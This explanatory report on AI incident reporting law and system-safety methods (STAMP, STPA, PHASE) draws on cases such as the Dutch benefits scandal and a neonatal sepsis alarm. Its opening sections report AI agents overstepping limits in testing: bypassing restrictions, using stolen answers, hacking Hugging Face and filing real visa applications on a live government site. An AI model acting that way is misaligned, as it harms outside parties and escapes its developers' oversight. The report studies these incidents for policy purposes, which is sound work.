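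Arnold and Llerena applied the state definition soon afterwards. Because the incident caused no mass harm or injury, only the deception category could apply. The agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and used stolen answers, which could count as deceiving the company, although they might just have been using every available means to solve the task. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking ability, not to provoke an attack on a real company, so the second condition was arguably met. The third was the hardest to meet, because the intrusion caused limited financial damage, far short of a catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena concluded that the laws arguably did not require a report. California's officials also decided that the incident was below their threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI.

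In Europe, OpenAI did notify the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Act made the incident reportable but that future incidents may escape the duty. Fischer and Presta are less sure that this incident was reportable, since it did not clearly lead to any of the four outcomes. The Commission's guidelines add cybersecurity breaches, which would strengthen the case that it was, but the guidelines do not bind a court.

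Even if they did, the wording would be ambiguous. The European Commission refers to breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure", and justifies this partly by the provider's separate duty to protect the model against attack. A company could read that as covering the theft of a model, but not a model that breaks into someone else's computers. But the guidelines also mention cyberattacks without specifying the victim, and refer to the provider's duty to reduce systemic risks. An agent that attacks outsiders is clearly such a risk, so the broader reading seems better, though a company facing a fine could reasonably argue for the narrower one.

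There is also a dispute over whether the Act applies to models in testing. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that lawmakers and legal experts find it unclear how the Act applies when a model leaves a supposedly closed test and affects real systems. At least one of the models behind OpenAI's agents was unreleased. If the exemption covers such escapes, the Act will be weakest for the newest models, which developers may run with fewer safeguards than the ones they sell.

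In practice, the company is the first to decide whether an incident must be reported. OpenAI reported the attack on Hugging Face but not two other episodes, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. In one, its agents had used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum. In the other, independent researchers alleged that its agents had tried to exploit a security flaw in RubyGems, an online software registry. OpenAI said that it could not confirm the allegation and that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks. Euractiv infers that the company may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly. That interpretation could be correct, but the AI Office can check it only if someone else tells it about the unreported episodes.

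The regulator decides later. Fischer and Presta report that the AI Office found OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack insufficient and opened an investigation. The EU was also investigating Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). These investigations may settle some of the questions about wording.

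### How wide should the duty be?

The main argument for a wide definition is that harmless events can give warning of harmful ones. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes a model that Anthropic was testing on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used it to file 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. A definition that requires harm would exclude this episode. But the episode revealed a dangerous state in Leveson's sense, in which the model could act on a live government system while its developers believed it was only practising. If the form had authorised payments, the same behaviour might have been costly.

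Anthropic itself reported the episode, and the White House responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately. An official is now designing a process for such reports, but the incident practices that federal agencies published the same month are voluntary. GovAI recommends legally requiring reports of near misses and of incidents during training, testing and internal use. It notes that the public learned of the recent escapes only from independent researchers, government evaluators, AI companies and the businesses the agents had breached.

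Under the state laws, a developer must report an event that caused none of the listed harms only if it involved deception and showed an increased risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena object that often nobody can tell whether it did until someone has investigated, so the report should come first, to supply the information needed to judge. They also argue that a government would learn little it didn't already know if the law required reports only of mass death or enormous damage.

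Supporters of narrow definitions also have the practical argument that a death is easier to establish than a possible death, and that a company can train its staff to recognise one. The OECD's test of whether an event "could plausibly lead" to harm would be difficult to enforce with fines, because a company and a regulator can honestly disagree about what is plausible. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), industry has broadly criticised even the AI Act's narrower terms as undefined or vague.

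The other difficulty is the number of reports. Suppose, with invented figures, that a benefits office scores 100,000 families' claims a year and the software wrongly flags 2,000 of them. Caseworkers correct 1,900 of these errors before any payment stops, and the other 100 families lose money. If every near miss had to be reported separately, this office alone would file 1,900 reports a year, or more than seven per working day. If many offices used such software, a small regulator could easily overlook an important report. The Commission wants its "large scale" condition to prevent this.

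A wide duty may also discourage companies from looking for problems, because a developer that must report whatever its tests reveal can reduce its obligations by testing less. Arnold and Llerena would counter this with minimum testing requirements, and GovAI proposes a trial of "safe harbour" rules to encourage companies to report early and candidly. The Commission already states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal notes.

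Much of the dispute arises because lawmakers use a single threshold for several purposes. A law needs a narrow, clear threshold for an urgent report, a full investigation or a fine, but it can require short notices about a much wider range of events. Arnold and Llerena propose roughly this, with brief reports for the wider category and more demanding disclosures for the narrow one. Companies could also combine minor events in periodic reports. The benefits office would then send four short tables a year, each with about 475 corrected errors and 25 suspended payments. If the number of corrected errors suddenly doubled while caseworkers were still catching most of them, the regulator could ask what had changed.

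Periodic figures would be especially useful for detecting discrimination. No single wrong score shows that software treats one group worse, so a company that waits for a recognisable incident may wait for years. A quarterly table of errors by sex or nationality could reveal the pattern without anyone having to decide which rejected claim was serious. But the office would need to hold data on claimants' sex or nationality, and the Dutch case shows that an authority can misuse records of nationality.

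## How does system safety explain harm from AI?

A regulator could see from a quarterly table of errors that a benefits office is harming people, but not how the harm comes about. To explain that, an investigator needs a theory of accidents. Leveson's theory, the Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), treats accidents as failures of control. In STAMP, people get hurt because nothing enforced a rule that would have kept the system out of a dangerous state.

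### Accidents as failures of control

An engineer can measure a valve's reliability on a test bench. Reliability is the probability that the valve will meet its specification for a given time under given conditions. But whether the valve is safe depends on its surroundings, as with the automatic door on a train. Leveson therefore calls safety an emergent property, meaning that it belongs to the whole system and arises from how the parts interact. A fraud score is similar, since it affects a family only when an office acts on it.

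An analyst using STAMP starts with safety constraints for the whole system and works down to the parts. In a chemical reactor, for example, the temperature must stay below a limit. If the designers decide to cool the reactor with a condenser, water has to flow into the condenser whenever catalyst enters the reactor. If they then let software operate the valves, the software has to keep the water valve open whenever the catalyst valve is open. A mechanical interlock could instead make it physically impossible to open the valves in the wrong order.

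Most systems have several layers of controllers. In Ontario, Canada, the province oversees the bodies that regulate drinking water, while local utilities add chlorine and test the water. Instructions pass down through the layers, and information about the results has to come back up.

The upper layers can fail too. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, the US House of Representatives looked beyond the faulty sensors and badly designed automation. According to Dobbe's summary of its findings, Boeing was under financial pressure to compete with Airbus, concealed problems from the authorities and had too much influence over its own oversight. The regulator could not control Boeing properly if Boeing was hiding information it needed.

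A controller at any level needs four things:

- a goal, which includes the safety constraints it has to enforce
- a means of acting on the process
- a way of observing the process
- a model of the process, meaning a picture of its present state and of how it will respond to an action

A thermostat has all four in a simple form. Its goal is a set temperature, it acts by switching the heating on or off, it observes through a thermometer, and its model contains little more than the current temperature and the target.

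In 1987, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge, in Belgium, with its bow doors open. The captain wanted a safe crossing and could have kept the ship at the quay, but he couldn't see the doors from the wheelhouse, which had no indicator light for them. The crewman who was supposed to close them was asleep in his cabin. The first officer, who normally stayed on deck to check, had gone to the wheelhouse early to keep to the schedule, as was common practice. The captain assumed the doors were shut and gave the order to sail. Water flooded the car deck, the ship capsized and 193 people died.

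His order was a control action based on a wrong process model. Leveson distinguishes four ways in which such an action can go wrong, and all four could occur in a benefits office. The office may take an unsafe action, such as stopping an eligible family's payments. It may omit a necessary one, such as restoring the payments when the family sends proof of income. It may act at the wrong time, for instance by reclaiming money before a court has heard the family's appeal. Or it may continue an action too long or end it too soon, as when a temporary suspension runs on for months after a caseworker has cleared the family. In STPA, the analysis method that Leveson built on STAMP, analysts use the same four errors to search for hazards.

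### Why reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient

Leveson lists seven common assumptions about accidents and replaces each with a new one. Dobbe's seven lessons apply these new assumptions to AI. The lesson that most directly affects AI developers is that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". In his 2025 policy brief, Dobbe complains that AI safety research still confuses safe systems with reliable models.

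A hypothetical case shows what the confusion can cost. Suppose a benefits office pays 500,000 households, and 1 per cent of them, or 5,000, are committing fraud. The office buys a detector that is right 99 per cent of the time, for guilty and innocent households alike. It flags 4,950 of the 5,000 guilty households. It also flags 1 per cent of the 495,000 innocent ones, which comes to another 4,950. The probability that a flagged household is guilty is therefore only one half:

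$$P(\text{fraud} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{0.99 \times 5{,}000}{0.99 \times 5{,}000 + 0.01 \times 495{,}000} = 0.5$$

The detector does exactly what the supplier promised, so it has not failed. The amount of harm depends on what officials do with a flag. The table compares four possible offices, using invented error rates for the officials.

| Detector's accuracy | What the office does with a flag | Innocent households flagged | Innocent households that lose payments |
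|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Stops payments at once | 4,950 | 4,950 |
| 99% | Has a caseworker check first, who clears nine in ten innocent households | 4,950 | 495 |
| 99.9% | Stops payments at once | 495 | 495 |
| 95% | Keeps paying during a full investigation, which clears 99 in 100 innocent households | 24,750 | About 250 |

Adding the caseworker protects as many innocent households as buying a detector that makes a tenth as many errors. The office with the worst detector does the least harm. Leveson illustrates the same principle with an old railway signal that fails safely, because its weighted arm drops to "stop" if the cable breaks.

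But with the 95 per cent detector, the office must investigate 29,500 households instead of 9,900, and an investigation can be distressing for people who have done nothing wrong. An office without enough staff might do better to buy the more accurate detector. Leveson's claim is therefore no reason to neglect accuracy, since the more accurate detector cuts the harm tenfold in an office that stops payments automatically.

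The caseworker's check also depends on what she believes about the software. If she has heard that the detector is "99 per cent accurate", she may assume that a flagged household is almost certainly guilty, when the chance is only 50 per cent. Her process model would then be wrong, and she would clear fewer innocent households. Dobbe therefore requires human controllers to have a model of the AI's behaviour as well as of the process they control.

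The harm could be treated as a reliability failure if the office were required to ensure that no innocent household lost its payments. That requirement makes sense for the office as a whole, but not for the detector, which has no control over payments. At the level of the office, then, the disagreement is partly about words. Leveson describes a chemical plant that reliably produces chemicals while releasing toxins. It counts as reliable only because "no releases" is missing from the definition of its job. Her practical advice is still sound, because somebody has to write down the missing constraint, and improving the components won't do that.

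Such omissions are common in software. A machine's materials limit how complicated it can become, but programmers can keep adding functions until nobody understands the whole. Leveson calls this problem the curse of flexibility. Dobbe quotes her finding that flawed requirements, not coding errors, caused nearly all serious accidents involving software over the previous twenty years. The home-care formula in Arkansas fits this only partly, because it contained a coding mistake.

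Training a machine learning model only makes correct outputs more probable, so it can reduce the number of dangerous outputs but not rule them out. Dobbe therefore advises developers to expect the model to fail and to concentrate on protecting people when it does. Leveson has similar doubts about expressing safety as a probability. An estimate that 1 per cent of innocent households will be flagged would be correct for both of the first two offices, yet one office harms ten times as many of those households as the other.

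### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Two real cases of fraud detection in the Netherlands are easy to confuse. One is System Risk Indication (SyRI), a legal instrument that let the government use statistical risk profiles to look for fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. In 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that SyRI and the legislation behind it violated the European Convention on Human Rights. In the passage Dobbe quotes, the court objects that the legislation did not specify which objective facts could justify the conclusion that someone posed a higher risk. Without that information, a household could hardly challenge its profile.

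Dobbe uses the childcare benefits scandal, which involved a different risk classification system, to show what happens when the conditions for control are missing. In his analysis, the system did not meet the observability condition because it used illegitimate inputs. It had no model of what a false accusation would do to a family, and its goals included no safeguards against false accusations. He links the action condition to the system's role in informing decisions.

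The authorities did meet this last condition, since they had ample power to stop payments and demand money back. That power made the other gaps dangerous, because a controller with bad information and no authority would have harmed nobody.

Dobbe wrote this in January 2022, while investigations were still under way, and concluded that AI systems had played a central role in causing the harm. He cites a narrower finding by the Dutch data protection authority that a risk classification system was used in the scandal. That finding does not establish how many of the families the software selected.

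The state's later criteria for compensation concern the conduct of the authorities. In Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), the junior minister responsible, Sandra Palmen, lists five signs that officials were biased against a parent, which is one of the grounds for compensation:

- they stopped the benefit without assessing the individual case
- they demanded too wide a range of documents
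- they carried out a "zero tolerance" investigation
- they noticed that information was missing and did not ask for it
- they refused or reduced the benefit over the slightest irregularity

The five criteria cover how officials treated a parent, not why they chose her for investigation, and none mentions an algorithm. This doesn't show that the algorithm was harmless, but it means that the number of people the state has compensated is not a count of the algorithm's victims.

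The list also suggests that the four conditions are better applied with the benefits authority as the controller instead of the software. Officials who stop a benefit without assessing the case, or who see a gap in the file and don't ask about it, are acting without observing. "Zero tolerance" describes a goal with no constraint to protect honest parents who make small mistakes. Correcting the software's inputs would have changed none of this. The authorities needed a constraint such as "no family loses its benefit until an official has examined its case and given it a chance to respond". Dobbe similarly argues that a proper model of the process would have led to legal protection for people who disputed the verdict.

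Such a model would also have to cover more than the benefit account. Besides the debts and lost homes, Dobbe reports that some parents divorced or killed themselves. The authorities also removed some victims' children from their homes. A government letter from September 2026 about measures to help these young people, reproduced in 1848.nl's *Voortgang Uithuisplaatsingen Kinderopvangtoeslagaffaire (UHP KOT)* (2026), describes how state interventions accumulated, beginning with the unjustified demands for repayment.

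The number of victims is now higher than Dobbe's figure of more than 26,000 families, though the two counts measure different things. According to Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), 69,577 parents had applied for compensation by the end of 2025, and the state had recognised 43,753 of them as victims. Recognised victims receive at least €30,000 each and about €40,400 on average. Total compensation had passed €1.7 billion by then, according to answers to parliamentary questions published by the Eerste Kamer (2026), the Dutch senate.

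In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims, as Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) recounts. NRC relied on internal documents and seven people closely involved in the assessments. If NRC is right, fewer than 24,000 of the recognised parents were victims.

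Palmen calls the report incorrect and incomplete. She disagrees with it about parents whose benefit the authorities had stopped because they supposedly hadn't answered letters. She explains that the records show only that a standard letter went out, not whether or how a parent responded, so they can't be used to determine who was a victim. She has also refused to reassess everyone, because that would be difficult and distressing. The exact number of victims may therefore never be known. The incomplete records were also a weakness in the original system, because without a full record of parents' replies the authorities had little chance of noticing their own mistakes.

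### The driver in Tempe

Uber's self-driving test car in Tempe had a driver on board to take over if the situation became dangerous. Most press coverage focused on the driver, who had been looking at her phone before the car hit a woman crossing the road. According to Dobbe, the US National Transportation Safety Board also identified the driver's role as the probable cause. But it found that Uber had contributed through poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of its drivers and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the loss of attention that sets in when a machine usually works. The board attributed all three to Uber's "inadequate safety culture".

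STAMP connects these findings. The driver was a controller with the power to brake, but she could use it only if she was watching the road and expected that the car might make a mistake. Hours of uneventful driving would teach almost anyone to expect that it wouldn't. A more reliable car could make this worse, because its driver would have fewer reminders that she was needed. Uber was the controller one level up, and its ineffective supervision meant that it did not properly check whether its drivers were paying attention.

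"Operator error" accurately describes what the driver did but doesn't fully explain the crash. If Uber had only replaced her, the next driver would have had the same monotonous task and the same poor supervision. Leveson advises investigators to ask why an action made sense to the person at the time. This advice is harder to accept when the action is looking at a phone in a moving car, but an investigator can hold the driver responsible and still ask why Uber's arrangements depended on her never doing it.

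The board had reached a similar conclusion about an earlier crash. In 2016 a Tesla driver in Florida died when his car, running on Autopilot, drove into a truck crossing the road. Tesla stated that neither Autopilot nor the driver detected the white side of the trailer against a bright sky. The board acknowledged errors by both drivers, but found that Tesla's design let people stop paying attention for long periods and that the car could not recognise a crossing truck. Dobbe derives two possible constraints from this. Either the car must be able to detect such a truck, or it must drive itself only where failing to detect one cannot create a hazard.

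He doubts that stricter rules for operators are enough, and recommends three of Leveson's design principles instead. Operators should have more than one way to keep the system safe, so that a single error can't block them. They should be able to act in steps and see the effect of each one, and to notice a reversible mistake before it does unacceptable damage. A benefits office could follow the last two principles by sending a warning and then phoning the family before it reduces a payment. A caseworker who has misread a fraud score would have two chances to discover the mistake before the family loses any income.

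### What causal chains miss and what they do well

Investigators have traditionally explained accidents as chains of events, each causing the next. Leveson tests this approach on the Bhopal disaster of December 1984, in which toxic gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in India killed at least 2,000 people. The chain begins with a worker who washed out some pipes without a safety disc to back up the valves. Water leaked into a storage tank and reacted violently with the chemical inside, and the wind carried the escaping gas into the surrounding neighbourhoods.

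The company and the Indian government both blamed the worker. But inserting the disc was the maintenance department's job, and the department's instructions didn't mention it. The supervisor who should have overseen the washing had lost his post to cost-cutting. An investigator could stop at any of these points and call it the root cause, and the choice may depend on which explanation is least embarrassing. Leveson cites research that found senior people tend to blame workers, while people lower down more often blame the organisation.

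Her main objection is that the chain omits the state of the plant. Managers had switched off the tank's refrigeration to save money and raised the temperature at which the alarm sounded from 11°C to 20°C. Two years before the accident, safety auditors had reported leaking valves and pipes being washed without the discs. She argues that even if the worker had inserted the disc that day, something else would probably have caused a release.

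This underlies another of the lessons, that systems tend to drift towards higher risk, especially when people are under pressure to cut costs. The drift usually consists of many small decisions that each seem reasonable. In the earlier fraud example, suppose the second office gives each caseworker twice as many files, so they clear only half of the innocent households instead of nine in ten. The number that lose payments rises from 495 to 2,475, although the detector is still right 99 per cent of the time. Testing the software would not reveal the change. Dobbe recommends audits, accident investigations and reporting systems that cover the whole operation, including the people affected by the decisions.

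Blaming an accident on the wrong event in the chain that led to it can result in more deaths. In 1972 a cargo door opened on a DC-10 airliner over Windsor, Ontario, and part of the cabin floor collapsed, but the pilot managed to land. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, blamed the baggage handler who had closed the door, and changed the design only to stop handlers from forcing it. In 1974 the same failure brought down a full DC-10 near Paris, killing 346 people.

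Leveson uses this case to argue against causal chains, but it only partly supports her argument. After the first accident, federal investigators and a subcontractor's engineers recommended changes to the aircraft's design, but the company did not follow their advice. They had understood the problem well enough without STAMP, and a better theory of accidents would not have forced the company to act. That required a regulator willing to order the changes, as the US aviation authority finally did after the Paris crash.

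Causal chains work well when a physical part breaks. Moisture can corrode a pressurised tank until it bursts, but an engineer can break this chain by coating the metal, thickening it or adding a disc that bursts before the tank does. Chains are also useful as a first step in an investigation. Leveson praises the investigators of the space shuttle *Challenger* accident for using one to find the immediate physical cause and then looking elsewhere for the reasons behind it.

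Courts and insurers need chains of events to decide who must pay. Leveson accepts this but wants to keep that decision separate from prevention, and the last of her seven new assumptions is that "blame is the enemy of safety". People who expect punishment will hide their mistakes. Dobbe recommends what the safety researcher Sidney Dekker calls a just culture, in which an organisation makes clear how it judges mistakes and who judges them, and allows people to appeal.

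STAMP need not excuse officials, though it may sound that way to people who have lost their homes. It assigns each safety constraint to a particular controller, so an investigation can establish who did not enforce it. But STAMP can't settle an individual claim for damages. According to the Ministerie van Financiën, Dutch parents who want the state to calculate their losses individually must show that a loss plausibly resulted from the benefits affair, and how large it was. A family that sold its house in those years therefore needs a chain of events connecting the sale to the state's demands for money.

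## How is a hazard found and removed, step by step?

A causal chain helps a court decide who must pay, but nobody can trace one until something has gone wrong. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is for use while a design can still change. Leveson and Thomas divide it into four steps:

1. Name the losses to prevent, the boundary of the system and its hazards.
2. Draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what.
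3. Find the unsafe control actions, meaning actions or omissions that would lead to a hazard.
4. Find the loss scenarios, which explain why those actions might occur.

The analyst turns the findings into safety constraints, and goes back to an earlier step whenever a later one turns up something new.

The handbook's main example is an aircraft's automatic brakes. Rismani and colleagues tried the method on three AI systems and wrote up the experience as a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). The simplest is the Dutch software that warns of late-onset sepsis in premature babies.

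### Losses, boundaries and hazards

Late-onset sepsis begins after the first week of life. Its symptoms resemble those of other conditions in newborns, and laboratory tests such as blood cultures detect it only once it has progressed. Doctors therefore often prescribe antibiotics on suspicion, although early antibiotics have side effects. Even in high-income countries, 39 per cent of sepsis cases in newborns end in significant disability or death. The hospital runs the software in "shadow mode", where it calculates scores for research while doctors treat the infants without it, so Rismani and colleagues had to simulate the use of alarms on the ward.

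An analyst starts by asking who has a stake in the system and what they value. On this ward the stakeholders are the infants, their parents, doctors and nurses, the hospital's management and the development team. The analyst then turns each value into a loss by stating its reverse. The study lists the death or injury of an infant, lost time, damage to the reputation of the doctor in charge, and loss of patients' privacy. A supplement with the detailed analysis adds loss of quality in both the care and the technology. The first loss can result from either a late diagnosis or antibiotics that the infant didn't need.

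The next step is to draw boundaries. Rismani and colleagues drew three, around the collection and processing of data, the development and evaluation of the model, and its use on the ward. Each has its own hazards. In the first, the team might mislabel the training data or collect too little. A less obvious hazard is that the data include measurements taken only because a doctor already suspected sepsis. If doctors order a certain blood test mainly for infants who worry them, a model could learn that infants who had the test often have sepsis. It would score well on old records but be useless as an early warning, because it would react only after the doctor had.

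The supplement names three hazards for the ward: the doctor misunderstands the software's output, wrongly diagnoses sepsis and prescribes antibiotics, or diagnoses sepsis too late. These do not follow Leveson and Thomas's rule against naming causes or components in a hazard, since misunderstanding an output is a cause of late diagnosis rather than a separate dangerous state. "An infant with sepsis goes undiagnosed for too long" would fit the rule better. It would also leave open whether the doctor, the laboratory or the software was responsible, whereas starting a hazard with "the doctor" makes the analyst more likely to look for the doctor's mistakes.

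### Drawing the control structure

In a control diagram, controllers stand above the things they control. Arrows pointing down are control actions, such as orders, and arrows pointing up are feedback. The downward arrows show who can direct whom, but not whether anyone will obey. Leveson and Thomas derive the arrows from each controller's responsibilities. If a doctor is responsible for deciding when to test, she needs to know the infant's condition, so the diagram needs an arrow that brings her that information. Drawing the diagram can be enough to expose a flaw, such as a controller who must make decisions about a process but receives no feedback from it.

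The diagram for the ward has four boxes, for the doctor, the laboratory, the infant and the warning software. The doctor is at the top and has two control actions. One is to order a blood culture from the laboratory, and the other is to diagnose the infant and prescribe treatment. The software sends her alarms as feedback, which she can take into account or not.

Now suppose the hospital requires doctors to use the alarms. Rismani and colleagues drew a second diagram for this case, in which the software moves above the doctor and the alarm becomes a third control action. The code hasn't changed, but an analyst now has to ask the same questions about the software as about any other controller, including what it can observe and how it would detect its own errors. If the software receives only heart rate and breathing, it can't detect that a nurse has just moved the infant, and the doctor who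 does know may no longer be free to disregard the alarm.

It is debatable whether the alarm is the controller. Leveson and Thomas distinguish control from triggering a response. A pilot who declares an emergency makes air traffic control react but has no authority over it. On the ward, the hospital's management made the rule and has the authority, while the software only applies the rule. Management is on the list of stakeholders but not in either diagram. Adding it at the top would show who could relax the rule if the alarm proved unreliable.

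The handbook treats such mix-ups as minor because a missing alarm will be found anyway, either as an unsafe control action in step three or as missing feedback in step four. They are minor for finding causes, but Rismani and colleagues also want the diagram to show who is accountable, and for that it matters a great deal whether the doctor could have ignored the alarm.

For simplicity, the diagram leaves out nurses and parents. But a nurse who notices an infant's colour provides feedback that doesn't depend on the software. An analysis without nurses also can't show that they might report less once they trust the alarm to do it for them.

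### Finding unsafe control actions

In the third step, analysts go through every downward arrow and ask how it could lead to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas write each answer in five parts: the controller, the type of error, the control action, the context and the resulting hazard. In their aircraft example, the automatic brake controller provides the brake command during a normal take-off, which could leave the aircraft too slow to fly. The context is essential because the same command is correct after landing.

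The four types of error are the same as in the benefits office, and the handbook describes the list as provably complete. The supplement reports twelve unsafe control actions across three control actions for the ward.

| Type of error | Doctor orders a blood culture | Doctor diagnoses and prescribes | Software raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted | No order when the infant needs the test | No treatment when the infant has sepsis | No alarm when the risk is high |
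| Given when unsafe | An unnecessary order | Treatment based on a misread warning | A false alarm, or too many alarms |
| Given at the wrong time | Too early or too late | Too early or too late | Too late |
| Too long or too short | Not applicable | None named | None named |

The empty places prompt the analyst to check for omissions. A test order has no duration, but a course of antibiotics does, and it could continue after doctors have ruled out an infection. The supplement's summary doesn't mention this possibility.

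In the five-part form, the first entry would read, "The doctor does not order a blood culture while an infant has late-onset sepsis, which leads to late diagnosis." The context has to be the infant's true condition. A common mistake is to write "while the doctor believes that the infant is well", because this builds in one explanation for the missing order and discourages analysts from looking for others.

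Leveson and Thomas hold that a false alarm can be unsafe even if a doctor makes the final decision, though developers may object. STPA examines the worst case, in which this safeguard doesn't work, and even a designer who trusts the safeguard would prefer the error not to happen.

### Explaining how they could happen

A controller can give an unsafe command for four reasons: it breaks down, it follows a bad rule for making decisions, it receives an unsafe command from another controller, or its process model is wrong. In the aircraft example, a wrong process model might cause the brake controller not to brake after landing. The wheels can stop turning for a moment during skid control while the aircraft is still moving fast. With no part broken, the controller might then correctly register a wheel speed of zero but wrongly treat the aircraft as stationary.

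A missing alarm can mislead a doctor in a similar way. In one scenario in the supplement, an infant develops sepsis and the software raises no alarm or raises it late. The doctor takes the lack of alerts to mean the risk is low, so she does too little or acts too late, and the infant may die or suffer lasting injury. In another, the software gives so many false alarms that staff ignore them or switch them off, and then miss a real one.

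Leveson and Thomas consider a scenario unfinished until it explains why the feedback was wrong. The reason may lie outside the ward, within one of the other two boundaries. The alarm might have stayed silent because the team trained the model on tests that doctors order only when they are already worried. A standard evaluation on old records could have missed this, and the doctor would have no way of finding out. The handbook also warns against listing single factors such as "alarm fatigue", because a list makes it easy to overlook how factors combine.

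In a second kind of loss scenario, the controller does the right thing but the hazard still arises. For example, a doctor may order a blood culture in time, but the laboratory may lose the sample. PHASE defines loss scenarios only as circumstances that could lead to an unsafe control action, so a team that followed this definition strictly could overlook the lost sample.

This step depends more on the analyst's imagination than the other three. *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) presents a more formal procedure. Each scenario has a fixed structure, much like the five parts of an unsafe control action, and the analyst builds scenarios from the top down instead of searching backwards from each unsafe action. The procedure is meant to help beginners who get stuck and to let reviewers see what is missing.

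### Turning findings into constraints

PHASE ends with the list of scenarios because Rismani and colleagues left writing safety requirements outside its scope. The constraints in the next table, which are not theirs, come from following the handbook's rule and reversing each finding for the ward.

| Finding | Constraint |
|---|---|
| Hazard: doctors diagnose sepsis too late | Doctors must diagnose sepsis early enough for treatment to work |
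| Unsafe control action: the doctor does not order a blood culture while an infant has sepsis | The doctor must order a blood culture whenever an infant has sepsis |
| Loss scenario: the doctor takes a silent alarm to mean low risk | The doctor must be able to tell a low score from a missing one |
| The hazard occurs despite these constraints | If a diagnosis is late, staff must detect the delay and start treatment at once |

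Simple reversal does not produce a usable second constraint. It works for "brake after landing" because an aircraft's sensors can detect a landing. But a doctor cannot obey "test whenever an infant has sepsis", because she would need to know the answer before ordering the test. The ward has to replace the infant's true condition with something staff can observe, such as an alarm or an agreed list of symptoms, and set a time limit. The handbook writes "TBD" ("to be determined") where engineers still have to find the right number, which in this case doctors would have to supply.

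Choosing the observable condition involves a trade-off between late diagnosis and needless antibiotics. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 of 100 infants develop sepsis. At one alert threshold, the software warns of 7 of them and gives false alarms for 9 healthy infants. At a lower threshold, it warns of 9 and gives false alarms for 27. The lower threshold gives two more infants a chance of early treatment but exposes 18 more to tests and perhaps drugs they don't need. STPA doesn't determine which threshold is better, but it makes the choice visible. Because every constraint traces back to a loss, the stakeholders can decide by ranking the losses.

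Leveson and Thomas also advise against naming a solution too early. The constraint "The doctor must be able to tell a low score from a missing one" could be met with a clock that shows when the software last calculated a score, a warning when a sensor comes loose, or a nurse who checks the equipment every hour. A constraint that demanded a new screen would rule out the cheaper options before anyone had compared them.

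### What PHASE changes

PHASE keeps the four steps and makes four changes. First, Rismani and colleagues sort losses into safety-critical ones such as death, performance-related ones such as wasted time, and sociotechnical ones such as loss of privacy or justice. The handbook already allowed any loss that a stakeholder finds unacceptable, so the change mainly helps analysts remember harms that engineers tend to forget. It also refers them to existing taxonomies of harm for ideas. The guideline recommends four to six losses and no more than ten.

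The image-generation case shows that the list of losses still depends on whom the analyst asks. In this case, a film-maker uses text-to-image software to sketch scenes for a client. The study derived six losses from the values of artists, engineers and specialists in responsible AI: creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality and reputation. The analysis found that the software could produce sexual images of people without their consent. But none of the six losses covers harm to the person in the picture, so "the system generates an unsafe image" counts as a threat to losses such as quality and reputation. Dobbe argues that vulnerable people should take part in designing a system and its controls, and this list might have been different if they had.

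The second change is to draw boundaries around the processes of making and using a model rather than around the model itself. This follows Leveson's advice on boundaries, because developers control which data they use and how they test, but have little control over what a large model learns from the data. With several boundaries, an analyst can trace a wrong diagnosis to missing data, a badly trained model or a doctor who misunderstood the alarm, and can find cases where two of these combined.

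The choice of boundary also affects which hazards an analyst finds, as the insulin case shows. Canadian researchers are developing software that learns how much insulin a diabetic patient needs and sets the dose on a pump without asking anyone. For the device in operation, the study names two hazards, a dose that is too large and one that is too small. It found 17 unsafe control actions, all of them technical, such as a glucose sensor that gives a wrong reading. None directly involved a social or ethical risk. Moving the boundary to the design of the software revealed a risk to particular groups that an analysis of the device alone would have missed. Developers might train the software in a simulation that leaves out some groups of patients, who would then get the wrong doses.

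The third change allows a component to have different roles in different settings, as the sepsis alarm does. The fourth adds loss scenarios in which a model's abilities change after release because the developers retrain it or people use it for something new. For instance, if the Dutch hospital began using its software on full-term babies, the old alert threshold might be wrong for them even though the model was the same.

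Rismani and colleagues call this last class of scenarios unique to AI and report finding it across their case studies. The handbook already mentions rules for decisions that become inadequate over time, though it doesn't cover software that acquires abilities nobody specified. There is also little published evidence for the new class. The supplement's summaries of the sepsis and insulin cases include no such scenario, and neither system was in routine use. In the closest example, from the image software, an overworked responsible-AI team fails to update the filters for harmful content, and the product is released with settings made for a different purpose. The idea is still sensible, because developers do update their models, but a team that wants to apply it will find few worked examples.

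The work needn't take long. In the image-generation case, the lead author spent about 10 to 12 hours on each boundary, not counting the eight interviews and the 15-participant workshop that supplied the information.

### Testing software that learns by trial and error

An analyst can draw the ward because its parts are separate. It is harder to draw a system trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A conventional drone might have one program to plan a route and another to avoid obstacles. A drone trained by reinforcement learning may have a single neural network that turns sensor readings directly into movements, so the analyst has no separate parts inside it to draw as boxes and arrows.

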